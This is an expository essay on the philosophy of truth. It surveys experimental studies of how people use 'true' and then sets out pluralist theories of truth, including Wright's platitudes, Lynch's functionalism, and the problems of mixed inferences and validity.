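In a study published in 1953, Næss gave 129 students at the University of Oslo groups of sentences to compare, rather than asking them for definitions. One group contained a plain sentence stating that the university library had a Bible, and three versions of it that began with "it is true that", "it is perfectly certain that" or "it is extremely probable that".

Næss asked the students which sentences expressed the same assertion, and told them to count two sentences as the same if they could imagine no circumstances in which they would accept one and reject the other. Of those who answered, 87% matched the plain sentence with the one containing "true", as we would expect from the equivalence schema. But 84% also matched the plain sentence with the one containing "perfectly certain", and only 10% with the one containing "extremely probable".

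These answers do not show that the students thought truth was certainty. When Næss used negative sentences about the same library, only 7% equated the version containing "true" with the one containing "perfectly certain", although 75% still equated the plain sentence with the one containing "true". Asay explains the pattern by the instructions, which asked when students would *accept* a sentence. On his reading, they thought that people should assert only what they are certain of, so anyone entitled to say that there is a Bible in the library is also entitled to say that this is perfectly certain. The students treated the negative sentences differently because people need weaker grounds to deny that something is certain than to deny that it is true. For example, someone with a lottery ticket can sensibly say "It's not certain that this ticket will lose" without saying "It's not true that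 this ticket will lose".

If he is right, the study did not measure sameness of meaning. It still shows that putting "it is true that" in front of a claim made no difference to when most of these students would accept it.

### Maria's missing watch

More recent researchers have asked people to judge particular statements. In *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, Reuter and Brun (2022) tested whether people call a statement true because it corresponds to the facts or because it coheres with the speaker's other beliefs. In one of their stories, Maria bought a 1990 Rolex Submariner a few years ago, so she tells a friend that she has one in her safe, but a burglar has already taken it. In another, Jill told Robert that she would go to a party, so he says that she is there, but she has changed her plans.

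Each of 91 participants read one story and answered a question such as "Was Maria's answer true or false?" Fifty-seven percent said that Maria's answer was true, and 60% said the same of Robert's, although most philosophers would expect nearly everybody to say "false". The researchers then repeated the experiment with 100 new people and spelled out what the speaker had said, as in "Was Robert's answer that Jill is at the party, true or false?" This time 23 people chose "true" and 24 "false" for Robert, while 32 chose "true" and 16 "false" for Maria.

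In a further experiment, the speakers were instead right by accident. Maria has forgotten that she bought the Rolex and says that it is not in the safe, which is correct only because of the burglary. 54% called her answer false and 35% called it true. In the matching story about Robert, who has forgotten that Jill said she would stay away, 65% called his answer true.

These numbers are surprising, but participants may have meant only that Maria was *truthful*, that she had good reason to say what she did, or that her answer was "true for her". Reuter and Brun tested these possibilities on 137 people. With the original question, 71% said that Maria's answer was true. The figure fell to 51% when participants first had to say whether Maria had answered to the best of her knowledge, which gave them a chance to defend her honesty before judging her answer. When the researchers asked whether her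 answer was "correct", 45% said yes. Of the 31 people in the first group who had called the answer true, six mentioned lying or truthfulness in their explanations. More wrote something like "It was true based on the information she had at the time".

So confusion with truthfulness probably accounts for some of the answers but not all of them. It also fits badly with the story in which Maria forgets about the watch. She is sincere there and the facts are as she describes them, yet most people called her answer false. (It is less clear what her answer failed to fit, since people may disagree about whether something she has forgotten is still among her beliefs.)

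### Six ways to ask the question

People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Truth and Perspective*, Ricciardi and Reuter used a version of the party story in which Maria says "Tom is at the party" because Tom had told her he would be there, and a similar story about whether Joe is in Boston. They analysed the answers of 435 English speakers, each of whom read one story and answered one of six questions about it. The table gives the share who said "yes", with the two stories combined.

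| Question, as worded for the party story | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

More people say "yes" when the question directs more attention to Maria. Of those who said "yes", 76% reported putting themselves in the speaker's shoes, compared with 16% of those who said "no". People who said "yes" also gave more weight to whether the speaker was honest.

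The 3% needs some care because the researchers left out anyone who failed a check question, and one of the checks was "Is Tom at the party?" It would have been odd for the remaining people to deny that Tom was there and then say it was true that he was. Still, the result means that they treated "Is it true that Tom is at the party?" and "Is Tom at the party?" as the same question, in line with the equivalence schema.

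The check also shows that the participants who called Maria's answer true did not think Tom's whereabouts depended on whom you ask. They had all agreed that he was not at the party.

Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations of the "yes" answers:

- "True" is ambiguous, and can mean either that a claim corresponds to reality or that the speaker's information justifies it.
- "True" has one meaning with a built-in reference to somebody's perspective, usually the judge's own, and the question leads some people to switch to Maria's.
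- "True" means corresponding to reality, but some people charitably add "based on what Maria knew" for the occasion.
- Some people unconsciously replace "true" with "truthful".

The researchers think that we do not yet have clear enough tests to choose among the first three. The second is closest to relativism, but even it gives little support to MacFarlane's version. On his theory, truth depends on the assessor's perspective, and the assessors here knew that Tom was absent. Those who said "yes" were judging by the information available to the *speaker*.

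If "true" is ambiguous, the same person should sometimes use it in one sense and sometimes in the other. An even split between people doesn't show that this happens. Experiments in English, German and Mandarin tested it by asking about 80 speakers of each language to judge both the party story and a story in which a student, Jennifer, gives the wrong chemical formula for sugar because her father told her so. Among the English speakers, 47% called the answer about the party true, 13% called the answer about sugar true, and 37% called the party answer true and the sugar answer false. German speakers answered similarly. Mandarin speakers chose "true" more often for both stories (72% and 30%), but the gap between the stories was about as wide.

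These people may have judged Jennifer more strictly because her father is a less reliable source about chemistry than Tom is about his own plans, or because they think facts matter more in science. Either way, most people in all three language groups judged a scientific claim by the facts, even when the speaker had a good excuse for being wrong.

Mankowitz (2024), in *One "True" Meaning*, doubts that this kind of evidence shows "true" to have several meanings. Reuter and Brun found no clear majority either way, and she points out that this variation needs explaining but is not itself evidence of ambiguity. She also applies linguists' tests for ambiguity. "Dog" can mean any member of the species or only a male, and we notice the switch between "Dogs mature later than bitches" and "Dogs can become pregnant at twelve months". Nothing similar seems to happen between "No statements about humour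 are true" and "It's true that corndogs are tasty". Her examples concern a supposed difference between factual and non-factual claims, so they don't directly explain the answers about Maria, but they do make it harder to believe that speakers routinely choose between senses of "true" without noticing.

### Do people take back claims about taste?

Kölbel gave a questionnaire to students at the start of three philosophy courses. According to Reuter and Brun, many students (a majority in one course) considered "Ali G is funny" to be true or false but also agreed that statements about what is funny cannot be true or false. Kölbel published no figures, so the survey shows little more than that people may be inconsistent in what they say about truth and humour.

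The retraction rule makes a more definite prediction. If MacFarlane is right about English, people whose tastes have changed should reject their earlier claims about taste and accept that they have to withdraw them. Markus Kneer tested this in experiments with more than 700 participants. They did not generally think that a speaker who used to like a food, and now dislikes it, had said something false or had to take it back. Their answers fitted contextualism, the view that the truth of a claim about taste depends on the speaker's tastes when they made it.

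In 2020, Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou found in experiments that people had no stable preference for either the old or the new standard. Which one people used depended on whether the speaker had gone from liking something to disliking it or the other way round. Neither contextualism nor relativism predicts this, since the direction of the change should not matter on either theory.

In 2014, Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin studied how people judge claims containing "might". In one story, Sally cannot be sure where Joe is and says "Joe might be in Boston". Then George gets an email showing that Joe is in Berkeley. Participants tended not to agree that what Sally said was false, although they did call her statement false when she had said flatly that Joe *was* in Boston. Yet they tended to agree that it would be appropriate for Sally to take back the claim with "might". Relativists had used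 the intuition that such claims are false as evidence for their theory, but most participants did not share that intuition.

People's willingness to let Sally take back the remark gives relativists only a little support. MacFarlane conceded to Raffman that people may drop a remark merely because it is out of date, and once the email arrives, there is no point in still saying that Joe might be in Boston. Calling a retraction *appropriate* is also weaker than saying that the speaker must make it, which is what the rule requires. The evidence against relativism has a problem too, because Knobe and Yalcin asked about "what Sally said", a wording that drew many people towards the speaker's point of view in the experiment on Maria and Tom. It may have made people more lenient towards Sally, though it can't explain why they were more lenient about "might" than about the flat claim.

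Taken together, the experiments on taste count against assessment-sensitivity as a description of how most English speakers use "tasty". They don't show that the idea is incoherent, and MacFarlane could still recommend it as an improvement on ordinary usage.

### Which subjects have one right answer?

Psychologists have also studied whether people think both sides of a disagreement can be right. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) gave people statements about facts, morals, social conventions and taste, told them that somebody else disagreed, and asked whether one side had to be mistaken. Participants treated factual statements as the most objective and matters of taste as the least. Moral statements came close to factual ones on average but varied a great deal. For example, participants were much more likely to think there was a right answer about robbing a bank than about abortion.

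Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) suspected that such results depend on whom people imagine disagreeing. They described a shocking act, such as stabbing a passer-by to test the sharpness of a knife, and two individuals who judged it differently. One was always a classmate of the participant, and the other was a second classmate, a member of an isolated warrior society in the Amazon, or an extraterrestrial with a psychology very different from ours. Participants rated how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. They mostly agreed when both judges were classmates, agreed less when one came from the warrior society, and tended to disagree when one was the extraterrestrial. Students in the United States and Singapore showed the same pattern.

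The researchers called this folk moral relativism, but it may be something weaker. A participant could reason that a being with no interest in human suffering doesn't mean by "wrong" what we mean by it. The classmate and the alien would then not be disputing the same proposition, and both could be right, just as a Celsius reading and a Fahrenheit reading can both be right. Participants could also take "neither has to be wrong" to mean that nobody could prove either of them wrong. Still, the answers undermine the assumption, common on both sides of the philosophical debate, that ordinary people are firm objectivists about morality.

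### What can usage prove?

Some philosophers want evidence of this sort to guide theories of truth. Wyatt (2018), in *Truth in English and elsewhere*, argues that functionalists, who explain truth by the role it plays, should rely on empirical evidence about ordinary thought. Asay, more cautiously, accepts that a survey can undermine a theory's defense if philosophers defend it on the grounds that it matches common sense, and he thinks Næss's interviews undermined any appeal to a single common-sense theory of truth. But he thinks we cannot simply infer what truth is from what people believe about it.

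The way people use words is better evidence for some claims than for others. Relativism about "tasty" is partly a theory of what an English word means, and a word's meaning depends on how people use it. So if speakers don't withdraw old claims about food when their tastes change, that is direct evidence against the theory. But no survey could settle whether there was a watch in Maria's safe, because that isn't a question about English. The researchers took the answer as given, since they had to tell participants the facts to test whether people judge truth by the facts or by the speaker's beliefs.

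Disagreement about the word can still cause misunderstanding. Someone who calls a politician's claim "true", meaning that it fits what the politician believes, may seem to deny facts that they would accept if asked directly. Reuter and Brun therefore recommend avoiding "true" where the two readings give different answers, and saying instead that Maria's answer was coherent with what she knew, but that the Rolex was not in the safe.

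## Are there different kinds of truth?

Even if "true" has a single meaning in English, what it takes for a claim to be true might differ from one subject to another. People talk of mathematical truth, moral truth and scientific truth. Monists about truth think these phrases only indicate what the truths are about. Pluralists think at least some of them refer to different ways of being true.

### Kinds of truths

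Consider four sentences:

- The cat is wet.
- 7 + 5 = 12.
- Murder is wrong.
- Buster Keaton is funnier than Charlie Chaplin.

Philosophers call the truth about the cat contingent, because the cat might have been dry, and the truth about the sum necessary, because 7 + 5 could not have been 13. We learn the first by looking and the second by calculating. Many people would not call the other two sentences, about morals and comedy, matters of fact.

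None of these differences requires more than one way of being true. A necessary truth is true in every possible world and a contingent truth only in some, but "true" means the same in both cases. How we find something out is also different from what makes it true, since a child who counts twelve apples and a logician who derives the sum from axioms arrive at the same truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) quotes the philosopher Mark Sainsbury, who holds that differences between trees, cruelty and humour explain why "this tree is an oak" is so unlike "burning live cats is cruel" or a comparison of comedians. We therefore don't need several senses of "true" to explain how these statements differ.

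Misak (2026) develops a pragmatist theory that gives a single account of what truth is but allows many methods of inquiry, so that beliefs about different subjects are true "for different kinds of reasons". Misak counts this as a kind of pluralism. Crispin Wright (2013), in *A Plurality of Pluralisms*, requires more. He agrees that physics and comedy offer different kinds of reasons for thinking something true, but considers this difference irrelevant. For him, a pluralist has to show that truth itself consists in different things.

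The variety of things that make propositions true is not enough to establish pluralism about truth. Deflationists point out that each truth has its own explanation, which Simon Blackburn illustrated in 1984 with waddling penguins and white snow, and this may seem to leave no single property of truth. Wright (1998), in *Truth: A Traditional Debate Reviewed*, replies with the example of being twice as old as one's oldest child. For Prince Charles, having this property means being twice as old as William, and for Wright it means being twice as old as Geoffrey, but it is the same property. Similarly, every true proposition represents things as being a certain way, and things are that way.

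### The scope problem

Pluralists support their view by pointing out that each traditional theory of truth is plausible for some subjects and implausible for others. Lynch calls this the scope problem in *Three Forms of Pluralism about Truth*.

The correspondence theory works well for beliefs about the wet cat. The cat and the water on its fur exist whatever anyone thinks, they affect our eyes and hands, and a belief about them is accurate if it matches them. But numbers have no location and affect nobody, so it is hard to see how a belief about 7 and 5 could match them in the same way. If "murder is wrong" corresponds to a fact, the world has to contain a moral fact that is independent of what anyone thinks or feels, and many philosophers doubt that such facts exist. Wright thinks the theory fits comedy particularly badly. People can say "it's true that Keaton is funnier" without agreeing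 that there are comic facts "out there" for their amusement to match.

The coherence theory works better for arithmetic. Plausibly, 7 + 5 = 12 is true because it follows from the axioms, and perhaps a moral claim is true because it belongs to a coherent system of moral beliefs. But the theory fails for claims about the cat. Bertrand Russell pointed out that a consistent work of fiction could include the sentence "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder", although the bishop died of natural causes. A consistent story could just as easily describe a dry cat as wet. Wright adds that whether propositions cohere seems to depend only on their content. If so, propositions that cohere do so in every possible world, which makes it hard to explain how the cat could have been dry. This is an advantage for arithmetic, because 7 + 5 could not have been anything but 12.

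Some pragmatists explain truth as what people would be justified in asserting after enough inquiry. This account is attractive for claims about comedy, since it is hard to imagine that Keaton is funnier than Chaplin but that nobody, however well placed, could ever tell. It is less attractive for a claim like "the cat is wet", because a cat could get wet and dry off before anyone saw it, leaving no trace. The cat would have been wet even though no inquiry could show it.

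In *On the Functionalization of Pluralist Approaches to Truth*, Cory Wright (2005; not Crispin Wright) tests the theories on ten propositions, including that Bellerophon rode the winged Pegasus. He finds it far from obvious that one theory can handle all of them equally well. He also finds that some propositions suit more than one theory. For example, a claim linking certain brain receptors to the loss of pleasure might be true because of a causal relation to the brain, or because it agrees with the rest of a scientific model. The scope problem therefore depends on judgments of plausibility, which are not always clear.

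Pluralists conclude that each theory is right about its own subjects and that its defenders were wrong to extend it to others. William James came close to this view in 1907. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth*, James held that all true beliefs are useful, but that observational beliefs might be useful because they can be verified, mathematical beliefs because they can be proved, and moral beliefs because they cohere with other moral beliefs.

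### Two ways to avoid pluralism

Someone who wants to keep the correspondence theory can deny that the troublesome sentences are true or false. Expressivists say this about moral sentences. But moral sentences behave like other sentences that can be true. We can negate them, wonder whether they are true, and put them after "if". We also say things like "I used to think eating meat was wrong, but now I realise I was mistaken", which implies a difference between seeming right and being right.

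Deflationists allow that all four sentences can be true, but only in the thin sense that the equivalence schema captures. If nothing more is involved, the traditional theories have nothing to be right or wrong about. Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, argues that the schema itself shows that something more is involved. Using a coin that nobody has looked at, we can put the argument as follows:

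1. A good reason to think that a claim is justified is a good reason to believe it and so, by the equivalence schema, a good reason to think that it is true.
2. The schema also implies that it is true that the coin did not land heads if and only if it is not true that it landed heads.
3. Justification does not work this way. Nobody is justified in believing that the coin landed heads, but nobody is justified in believing that it did not.
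4. So truth and justification are different standards for beliefs, even though we can only try to meet one by trying to meet the other.
5. Something has to explain what meeting the standard of truth consists in, and the equivalence schema does not.

Deflationists reply that the schema does explain it, because the belief that snow is white meets the standard if and only if snow is white. Wright answers that we can understand this reply only if we already grasp the difference between snow being white and our being justified in believing it is, and that this difference is what needed explaining. The argument is strong up to step 4, but a deflationist can resist step 5 by saying that facts about snow and coins are all anyone needs to understand the difference, and that no further property of truth would make it clearer.

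### Wright's platitudes

Wright thinks we can describe the concept of truth by collecting principles that seem obvious on reflection, which he calls platitudes. His list includes these:

- *Transparency.* To assert something is to present it as true, and to believe, doubt or fear something is to believe, doubt or fear that it is true.
- *Opacity.* Some truths may be beyond a particular thinker, and perhaps beyond everyone.
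- *Embedding.* If a claim can be true or false, so can its negation and its combinations with other such claims.
- *Correspondence.* A true proposition accurately reflects how matters stand.
- *Contrast.* A proposition can be true without being justified, and justified without being true.
- *Stability.* If a proposition is ever true, it always is.
- *Absoluteness.* Propositions are not more or less true. If they are true at all, they are completely true.

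Two of these platitudes have misleading names. "Absoluteness" concerns degrees of truth, not whether truth varies with who is judging. The correspondence platitude is much weaker than the correspondence theory, because even people who doubt that there are comic facts can agree that a true remark about Keaton tells it like it is.

On this view, the platitudes fix the concept of truth for every subject, but the property that satisfies them may differ between domains. Wright compares truth to water. The concept of water is roughly that of a colourless, tasteless liquid found in lakes and rivers, while the property of being water is being composed of H₂O. The analogy is imperfect because chemists had to discover the composition of water, whereas Wright thinks we can work out what truth consists in by reflection.

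Wright suggests that truth in some domains is superassertibility. A proposition is superassertible if someone could obtain a justification for it that would survive any amount of further investigation. For example, a detective may have good evidence that the gardener committed a murder and then find a film showing that the gardener was elsewhere. The detective's belief was justified but not superassertible.

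Superassertibility cannot be what truth is everywhere, because people must in principle be able to get evidence for a superassertible proposition, and nobody can get evidence that the cat that dried off unseen was ever wet. But if Wright is right, in some domains, perhaps including comedy, nothing is true unless someone could have evidence for it. In such a domain, superassertibility can satisfy the platitudes. For example, an unpublished joke may be funny before anyone is justified in saying so, as the contrast platitude requires. Wright suggests that in set theory, the mathematics of collections, truth may instead consist in coherence with a basic conception of what sets are. Truths about cats and planets may need correspondence.

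### Truth as a job

Lynch also starts from ordinary beliefs about truth, including that it is good to believe what is true, that believing something does not make it so, and that justified beliefs may be false. He takes these beliefs to describe the job that truth does. More than one property may do this job, just as a kidney and a dialysis machine both filter blood, though by different means. Correspondence might do it for claims about cats, and membership of a coherent moral system might do it for claims about murder. Lynch calls this view alethic functionalism ("alethic" means having to do with truth). In its original version, a proposition is true when it has some property that does the job, and truth is the general property of having such a property.

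Wright points out that the comparison with kidneys is inexact. A kidney filters blood, but a true proposition does no job by being true. If anything fills the role, it is properties like correspondence, not the propositions that have them. Lynch gave up the original version for other reasons. One is that the general property may lack a feature that truth is supposed to have, which is being a goal of inquiry. It is doubtful that the property of *having a property that is a goal of inquiry* is itself such a goal.

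He therefore suggested that truth is a single property whose defining features are part of correspondence in one domain and part of some other property in another. He compared this to how being red is part of being scarlet. On this view, a proposition about a cat is true *in* corresponding to the facts, much as a scarlet coat is red in being scarlet.

### Three forms of pluralism

Wright and Lynch disagree about whether all truths have something substantial in common. Their proposals are two forms of pluralism about truth. A third, simpler form is the idea that "true" is ambiguous.

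| Form | Concepts of truth | What all truths share | A comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Several | Only the word "true" | "Funny", meaning comical or suspicious |
| Strong pluralism (Wright) | One | Only that they fall under the concept | "The colour of the sky at noon", which is blue on some days and grey on others |
| Moderate pluralism (Lynch) | One | A general property of truth, which they have by having more specific ones | Winning, which takes checkmate in chess and more goals in football |

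Few pluralists accept that "true" is ambiguous. Lynch gives the example of a believer who says that everything God believes is true. The believer means that all of it is simply true, not that each part is true in one sense or another. Lynch also thinks this form of pluralism denies what it set out to defend, because if "true" stood for several unrelated properties, we could stop using the word and talk about those properties instead. He quotes Nietzsche's notebook entry about the many kinds of truths against this view.

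Strong pluralists face a similar worry about properties. Lynch objects that if truths about cats and truths about murder share only a concept, Wright's view is close to deflationism. Wright can answer that truths within each domain still share a substantial property. Wyatt (2014), in *Pluralism and the Absence of Truth*, goes further and concludes that pluralists should deny that there is any such property as truth.

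Moderate pluralists hold that all truths share a single property but can have it in different ways. Douglas Edwards developed a comparison with winning. Chess players win by giving checkmate and football teams by scoring more goals, but both have the property of being winners. For Gila Sher, truth is always correspondence, but correspondence takes different forms. Sentences about physical objects correspond to the physical structure of the world, whereas moral sentences correspond, perhaps, to its psychological or social structure.

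The Stanford Encyclopedia supports Sainsbury with a different sporting comparison. A footballer can score from a corner kick or off a defender's foot, but scoring a goal is still one property. The question is whether truth in physics and truth in comedy are like two goals in one match or like victories in two different games. If no truth about comedy can lie beyond all possible evidence, pluralists take this as a sign that truth in comedy consists in something different. A monist can reply that what is funny depends on what people can find funny, so facts about comedy are never beyond everyone's reach. This explains the same observation by a difference in subject matter rather than a difference in truth. So the scope problem gives a weaker reason for pluralism than it first seems to, unless one already accepts, from something like Wright's argument against deflationists, that truth must consist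 in some property.

Ulatowski's argument from how people use "true" does not depend on the scope problem, but it faces Asay's objection that we cannot simply infer what truth is from what people believe about it.

### Pluralism with and without relativism

Pluralism about truth is the view that there are different kinds of truth, or ways of being true, while relativism is the view that the truth of a single proposition can vary with perspective. A person can accept either view without the other. The two can sound alike, though, and Wyatt and Lynch's *From one to many* describes a common "pluralizing tendency" in Lynch's and Wright's pluralist theories and in MacFarlane's relativism.

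A coherence theorist could be a relativist without being a pluralist, by replying to Russell that "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" is true relative to the novel's system of propositions and false relative to ours. On this view, truth in every subject is coherence with a system, and is relative to that system. Wright calls this an extreme and unappealing form of relativism.

A pluralist can hold that each way of being true is absolute. Suppose that 7 + 5 = 12 is true because it follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Whether it follows does not depend on who checks, so it is true for everyone, including people who have never heard of the axioms. A relativist about arithmetic would have to add that other axioms make the same proposition false and that no set of axioms is privileged. Pluralism implies neither claim.

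Cory Wright describes an even more radical pluralism, in which one proposition can have several truth properties. "Murder is wrong" might be true both because accepting it has good consequences and because it coheres with ethical theory. A proposition with only one of these properties would be true in one way but not in another. This is the closest pluralism comes to relativism, but truth still doesn't depend on perspective, because everybody could agree about which properties the proposition has.

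It is also possible to combine pluralism with relativism about a single domain. Ferrari and Moruzzi, in *Ecumenical Alethic Pluralism*, do this with three examples:

- The mass of the Moon is about 7.35 × 10²² kilograms. This is true because it stands in a causal relation of correspondence to a fact that does not depend on anyone's mind.
- Prime numbers become less common as they get larger. A promising account is that this is true because it follows from the standard axioms for whole numbers.
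- "This sushi is delicious" is true only relative to a person at a time, and what makes it true is that person's pleasure in eating the sushi.

Ferrari and Moruzzi argue that truth and justification can diverge for claims about the Moon, but not for claims about taste. People who know nothing about the Moon's mass are not justified in accepting or rejecting the figure for it, yet the figure is correct. But people who have eaten the sushi can tell whether they enjoyed it. For people who have never eaten it, the theory implies that the sushi is neither tasty nor distasteful, which Ferrari and Moruzzi admit is unintuitive. Since truth about taste never diverges from justification, Wright's argument against deflationists does not apply to taste. Ferrari and Moruzzi therefore think that truth is an independent standard for beliefs about the Moon and about numbers, but not for judgments of taste.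 In *Normative Alethic Pluralism*, Ferrari defends a pluralist view of how truth governs judgment.

The theory makes it very hard to be wrong about taste. If diners learn that a pill altered the flavour of their sushi, they are still justified in calling it delicious, because only the experience of eating it counts as evidence. This conflicts with Crispin Wright's example of eating pâté after brushing one's teeth. Ferrari and Moruzzi also hold that if diners later come to dislike sushi, then from their new perspective it was never tasty. Most participants in Markus Kneer's experiments did not judge earlier claims about food in this way.

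A pluralist who accepts a relativist account of taste, such as MacFarlane's or Kölbel's, can still say that truth about the Moon is correspondence to the facts. Relativism about taste is plausible because flavour depends on the taster, whereas the Moon's mass does not depend on who measures it. A pluralist can therefore be a relativist about taste and an absolutist about astronomy, but still has to explain what makes a mixed claim true, such as the claim that a cat is both wet and funny.

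## If truth comes in kinds, how can one argument combine them?

Suppose a cat falls into a fishpond and climbs out looking offended. Someone who sees it might reason:

1. This cat is wet.
2. This cat is funny.
3. So this cat is wet and funny.

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, so valid arguments preserve truth. A pluralist might say that (1) is true because it corresponds to a fact, and that (2) is true because it is superassertible, meaning that it can be justified in a way that further investigation would not upset. If the premises are true in different ways, it is unclear what the argument preserves. Christine Tappolet raised this problem in 1997, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an example about a cat that is wet and funny.

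Pluralists who think that "true" is ambiguous have the most trouble. On their view the argument equivocates, because "true" means different things when applied to different premises. Crispin Wright avoids this charge because he thinks there is one concept of truth, but he still has to say which property the argument preserves.

Cotnoir (2013), in *Validity for Strong Pluralists*, says Tappolet leaves pluralists three options. They can deny that such arguments are valid, accept a general truth property that all truths share, or change the definition of validity. Denying that the arguments are valid would rule out much moral reasoning. Cotnoir gives the example of arguing that torture is wrong, the United States tortured prisoners at the Abu Ghraib prison, and so the United States did something wrong. If pluralists accept a general truth property, Tappolet asks, "why isn't it the only one we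 need?"

A pluralist could reply that logic does not need truth, because textbooks give rules for reasoning, such as the rule that anyone who has established two claims may join them with "and". Tappolet answers that these rules work the same way for every supposed kind of truth, so the kinds make no difference to reasoning. Cotnoir thinks other inferences do distinguish them. If a joke is funny, it may follow that somebody could know it is funny, but if a cat is wet, it does not follow that anybody could know it is wet.

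### Compounds and generalisations

The conclusion of the cat argument also raises the question of how a conjunction can be true when its parts are true in different ways. The conjunction can't be true by correspondence, because on this view there are no comic facts for half of it to match. Nor can it always be true by being superassertible. If the cat got wet this morning and dried off unseen, then "this cat was wet this morning and is funny" may be true even though nobody could ever justify the first half.

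"This cat is wet or funny" seems to be true in one way if the cat is only wet and in another if it is only funny, and it is unclear what to say if it is both. "If this cat is wet, it is funny" is harder still. Logic textbooks usually treat this sentence as false only when the cat is wet and not funny. It is therefore true of a dry, unfunny cat, even though neither half is then true in any way.

We could rank the ways of being true from heavier to lighter, then give a conjunction the lighter of its parts' values and a disjunction the heavier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "heat is mean molecular kinetic energy and manslaughter is a felony", which would be true in the way legal claims are. This gives every compound a value, but it is odd to count a claim as legally true when one of its parts is about physics.

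Generalisations cause similar trouble. Suppose Ana talks about cats, jokes, arithmetic and morals, and a friend who missed most of it says "Everything Ana said is true". If claims about arithmetic and morals are true in some way other than corresponding to the facts, the friend can't mean that everything Ana said corresponds to the facts. The friend also can't list the right kinds of truth without knowing what she said. The definition of validity and the rule that a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are true are also generalisations about claims on every subject.

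### Adding a general truth property

The simplest reply is to add a general truth property to the local ones. A claim is generally true if it corresponds to the facts, is superassertible, or has any other local truth property. Michael Lynch extends this to compounds, so that a conjunction is true when each of its parts has some property that plays the role of truth. Valid arguments then preserve general truth, and the friend attributes general truth to everything Ana said.

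Accepting a general truth property means giving up strong pluralism, the view that truths on different subjects share no truth property. Strong pluralism is hard to defend, because anyone who accepts a separate truth property for each subject seems able to define a general one by joining them with "or". Some strong pluralists answer that not every such definition picks out a genuine property. Teapots and prime numbers are all "teapots or prime numbers", but they have nothing else in common, and perhaps general truth is like that.

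Other pluralists accept general truth but treat it as less basic. A claim about a cat has general truth because it corresponds to a fact, not the other way round. This answers Tappolet's question, but Lynch thinks truth must be what people aim at when they inquire, and it is unclear whether such a thin property can be.

Douglas Edwards tried to do without general truth by proposing that mixed conjunctions are true in a special way, because each part is true in its own way. Cotnoir (2009), in *Generic truth and mixed conjunctions*, objects that this lets general truth in "through the 'back door'". For example, "This cat is wet and this cat is wet" is true in the special way exactly when "this cat is wet" is true in some way. The same holds for any claim joined to itself, so a claim is true in the general sense when its conjunction with itself is true in Edwards's special way.

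Cotnoir points out in *Pluralism and Paradox* that general truth also brings in the liar paradox. By the equivalence schema, "This sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true. Every theory of truth has to deal with this, but strong pluralists have a way out that others lack. They can say that "This sentence is not true in the way appropriate to physics" doesn't belong to physics. It therefore isn't true in that way, which is what it states, so it can be true in a different way. A sentence that denies having this different kind of truth must belong to yet another domain, and so on without end.

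If we can join infinitely many kinds of truth with "or", we can form a sentence stating that it has none of them, and the paradox returns. Cotnoir therefore advises pluralists to reject infinitely long disjunctions. In *Truth as None and Many*, Gamester argues that this solution suits pluralists who assign kinds of truth by logical form, but not those who assign them by domain.

### Cotnoir's definition of validity

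Cotnoir also tries to define validity for strong pluralists without relying on any property that all truths share. Suppose there are just two domains, physical and comic. He gives each claim a pair of numbers, one for each domain, where 1 means that the claim has that domain's truth property. A simple claim has at most one 1, so "this cat is wet" has the value (1, 0) if it is true and (0, 0) if it is false. Compounds get their values one place at a time:

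- "Not" turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.
- "And" takes the lower of the two numbers.
- "Or" takes the higher.

One value is at or below another if it is no higher in either place, so a claim with the second value has every truth property that a claim with the first value has. An argument is valid if the value of its premises joined by "and" is at or below the value of its conclusion, whatever values we assign to its simple claims.

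The cat argument passes because its conclusion is just its premises joined by "and". The argument "this cat is wet or funny, so this cat is wet" fails because, if the cat is dry and funny, the premise has the value (0, 1) and the conclusion has the value (0, 0). Cotnoir proves that the valid arguments of this kind are exactly those of classical propositional logic, so nobody has to change how they reason.

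The trouble is with the values themselves. The middle column of the table gives them for a cat that really is wet and funny.

| Sentence | With two numbers | With a third number |
|---|---|---|
| This cat is wet | (1, 0) | (1, ½) |
| This cat is funny | (0, 1) | (½, 1) |
| This cat is not wet | (0, 1) | (0, ½) |
| This cat is wet and funny | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |
| This cat is wet or funny | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

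"This cat is wet and funny" is false in both domains, and has the same value as the contradiction "this cat is wet and not wet". Cotnoir considers the objection that the premises "this cat is wet" and "this cat is funny" would then entail any conclusion. He replies that validity depends on every possible assignment of values, including those that put both premises in one domain, where their conjunction can be true. This answers the objection, but it means someone can reason validly from two truths to a conclusion that is not true in any way. Cotnoir treats mixed conjunctions as a separate problem with its own solution.

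It is also strange that "this cat is not wet" has the comic kind of truth. Cotnoir offers a version, shown in the last column, that adds a third number, ½, for claims that are undefined in a domain. There, "this cat is not wet" is simply false in the physical domain. But the conjunction is undefined in both domains, and the logic is no longer classical, since it lacks the law that every claim is either true or has a true negation, and the rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

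Strollo (2024), in *Strong Alethic Pluralism and the Fragmentation of Logical Validity*, finds a problem even in arguments that stick to one subject. For a strong pluralist, an argument about wet cats is valid because it preserves correspondence, while an argument about jokes is valid because it preserves superassertibility. So there are at least as many kinds of validity as of truth, and logicians who think they study a single kind of validity are mistaken. Cotnoir's definition seems to avoid this problem, since it compares values in the same way for every argument.

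### Truth without a property

Zhang (2024), in *A quasi-deflationary solution to the problems of mixed inferences and mixed compounds*, borrows from deflationism. We can say what it takes for the cat argument to be valid without using the word "true": necessarily, if this cat is wet and this cat is funny, then this cat is wet and funny. We need "true" only to generalise this to all arguments, just as the friend needs it to endorse everything Ana said. Zhang concludes that "true" in the definition of validity is a device for generalising and does not stand for a property. The definition therefore does not limit how many truth properties one argument can involve.

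Strong pluralists have an independent reason to accept this. They hold that no truth property belongs to all truths. If "true" named one of these properties, "Every truth is true" would be false, but it is obviously correct.

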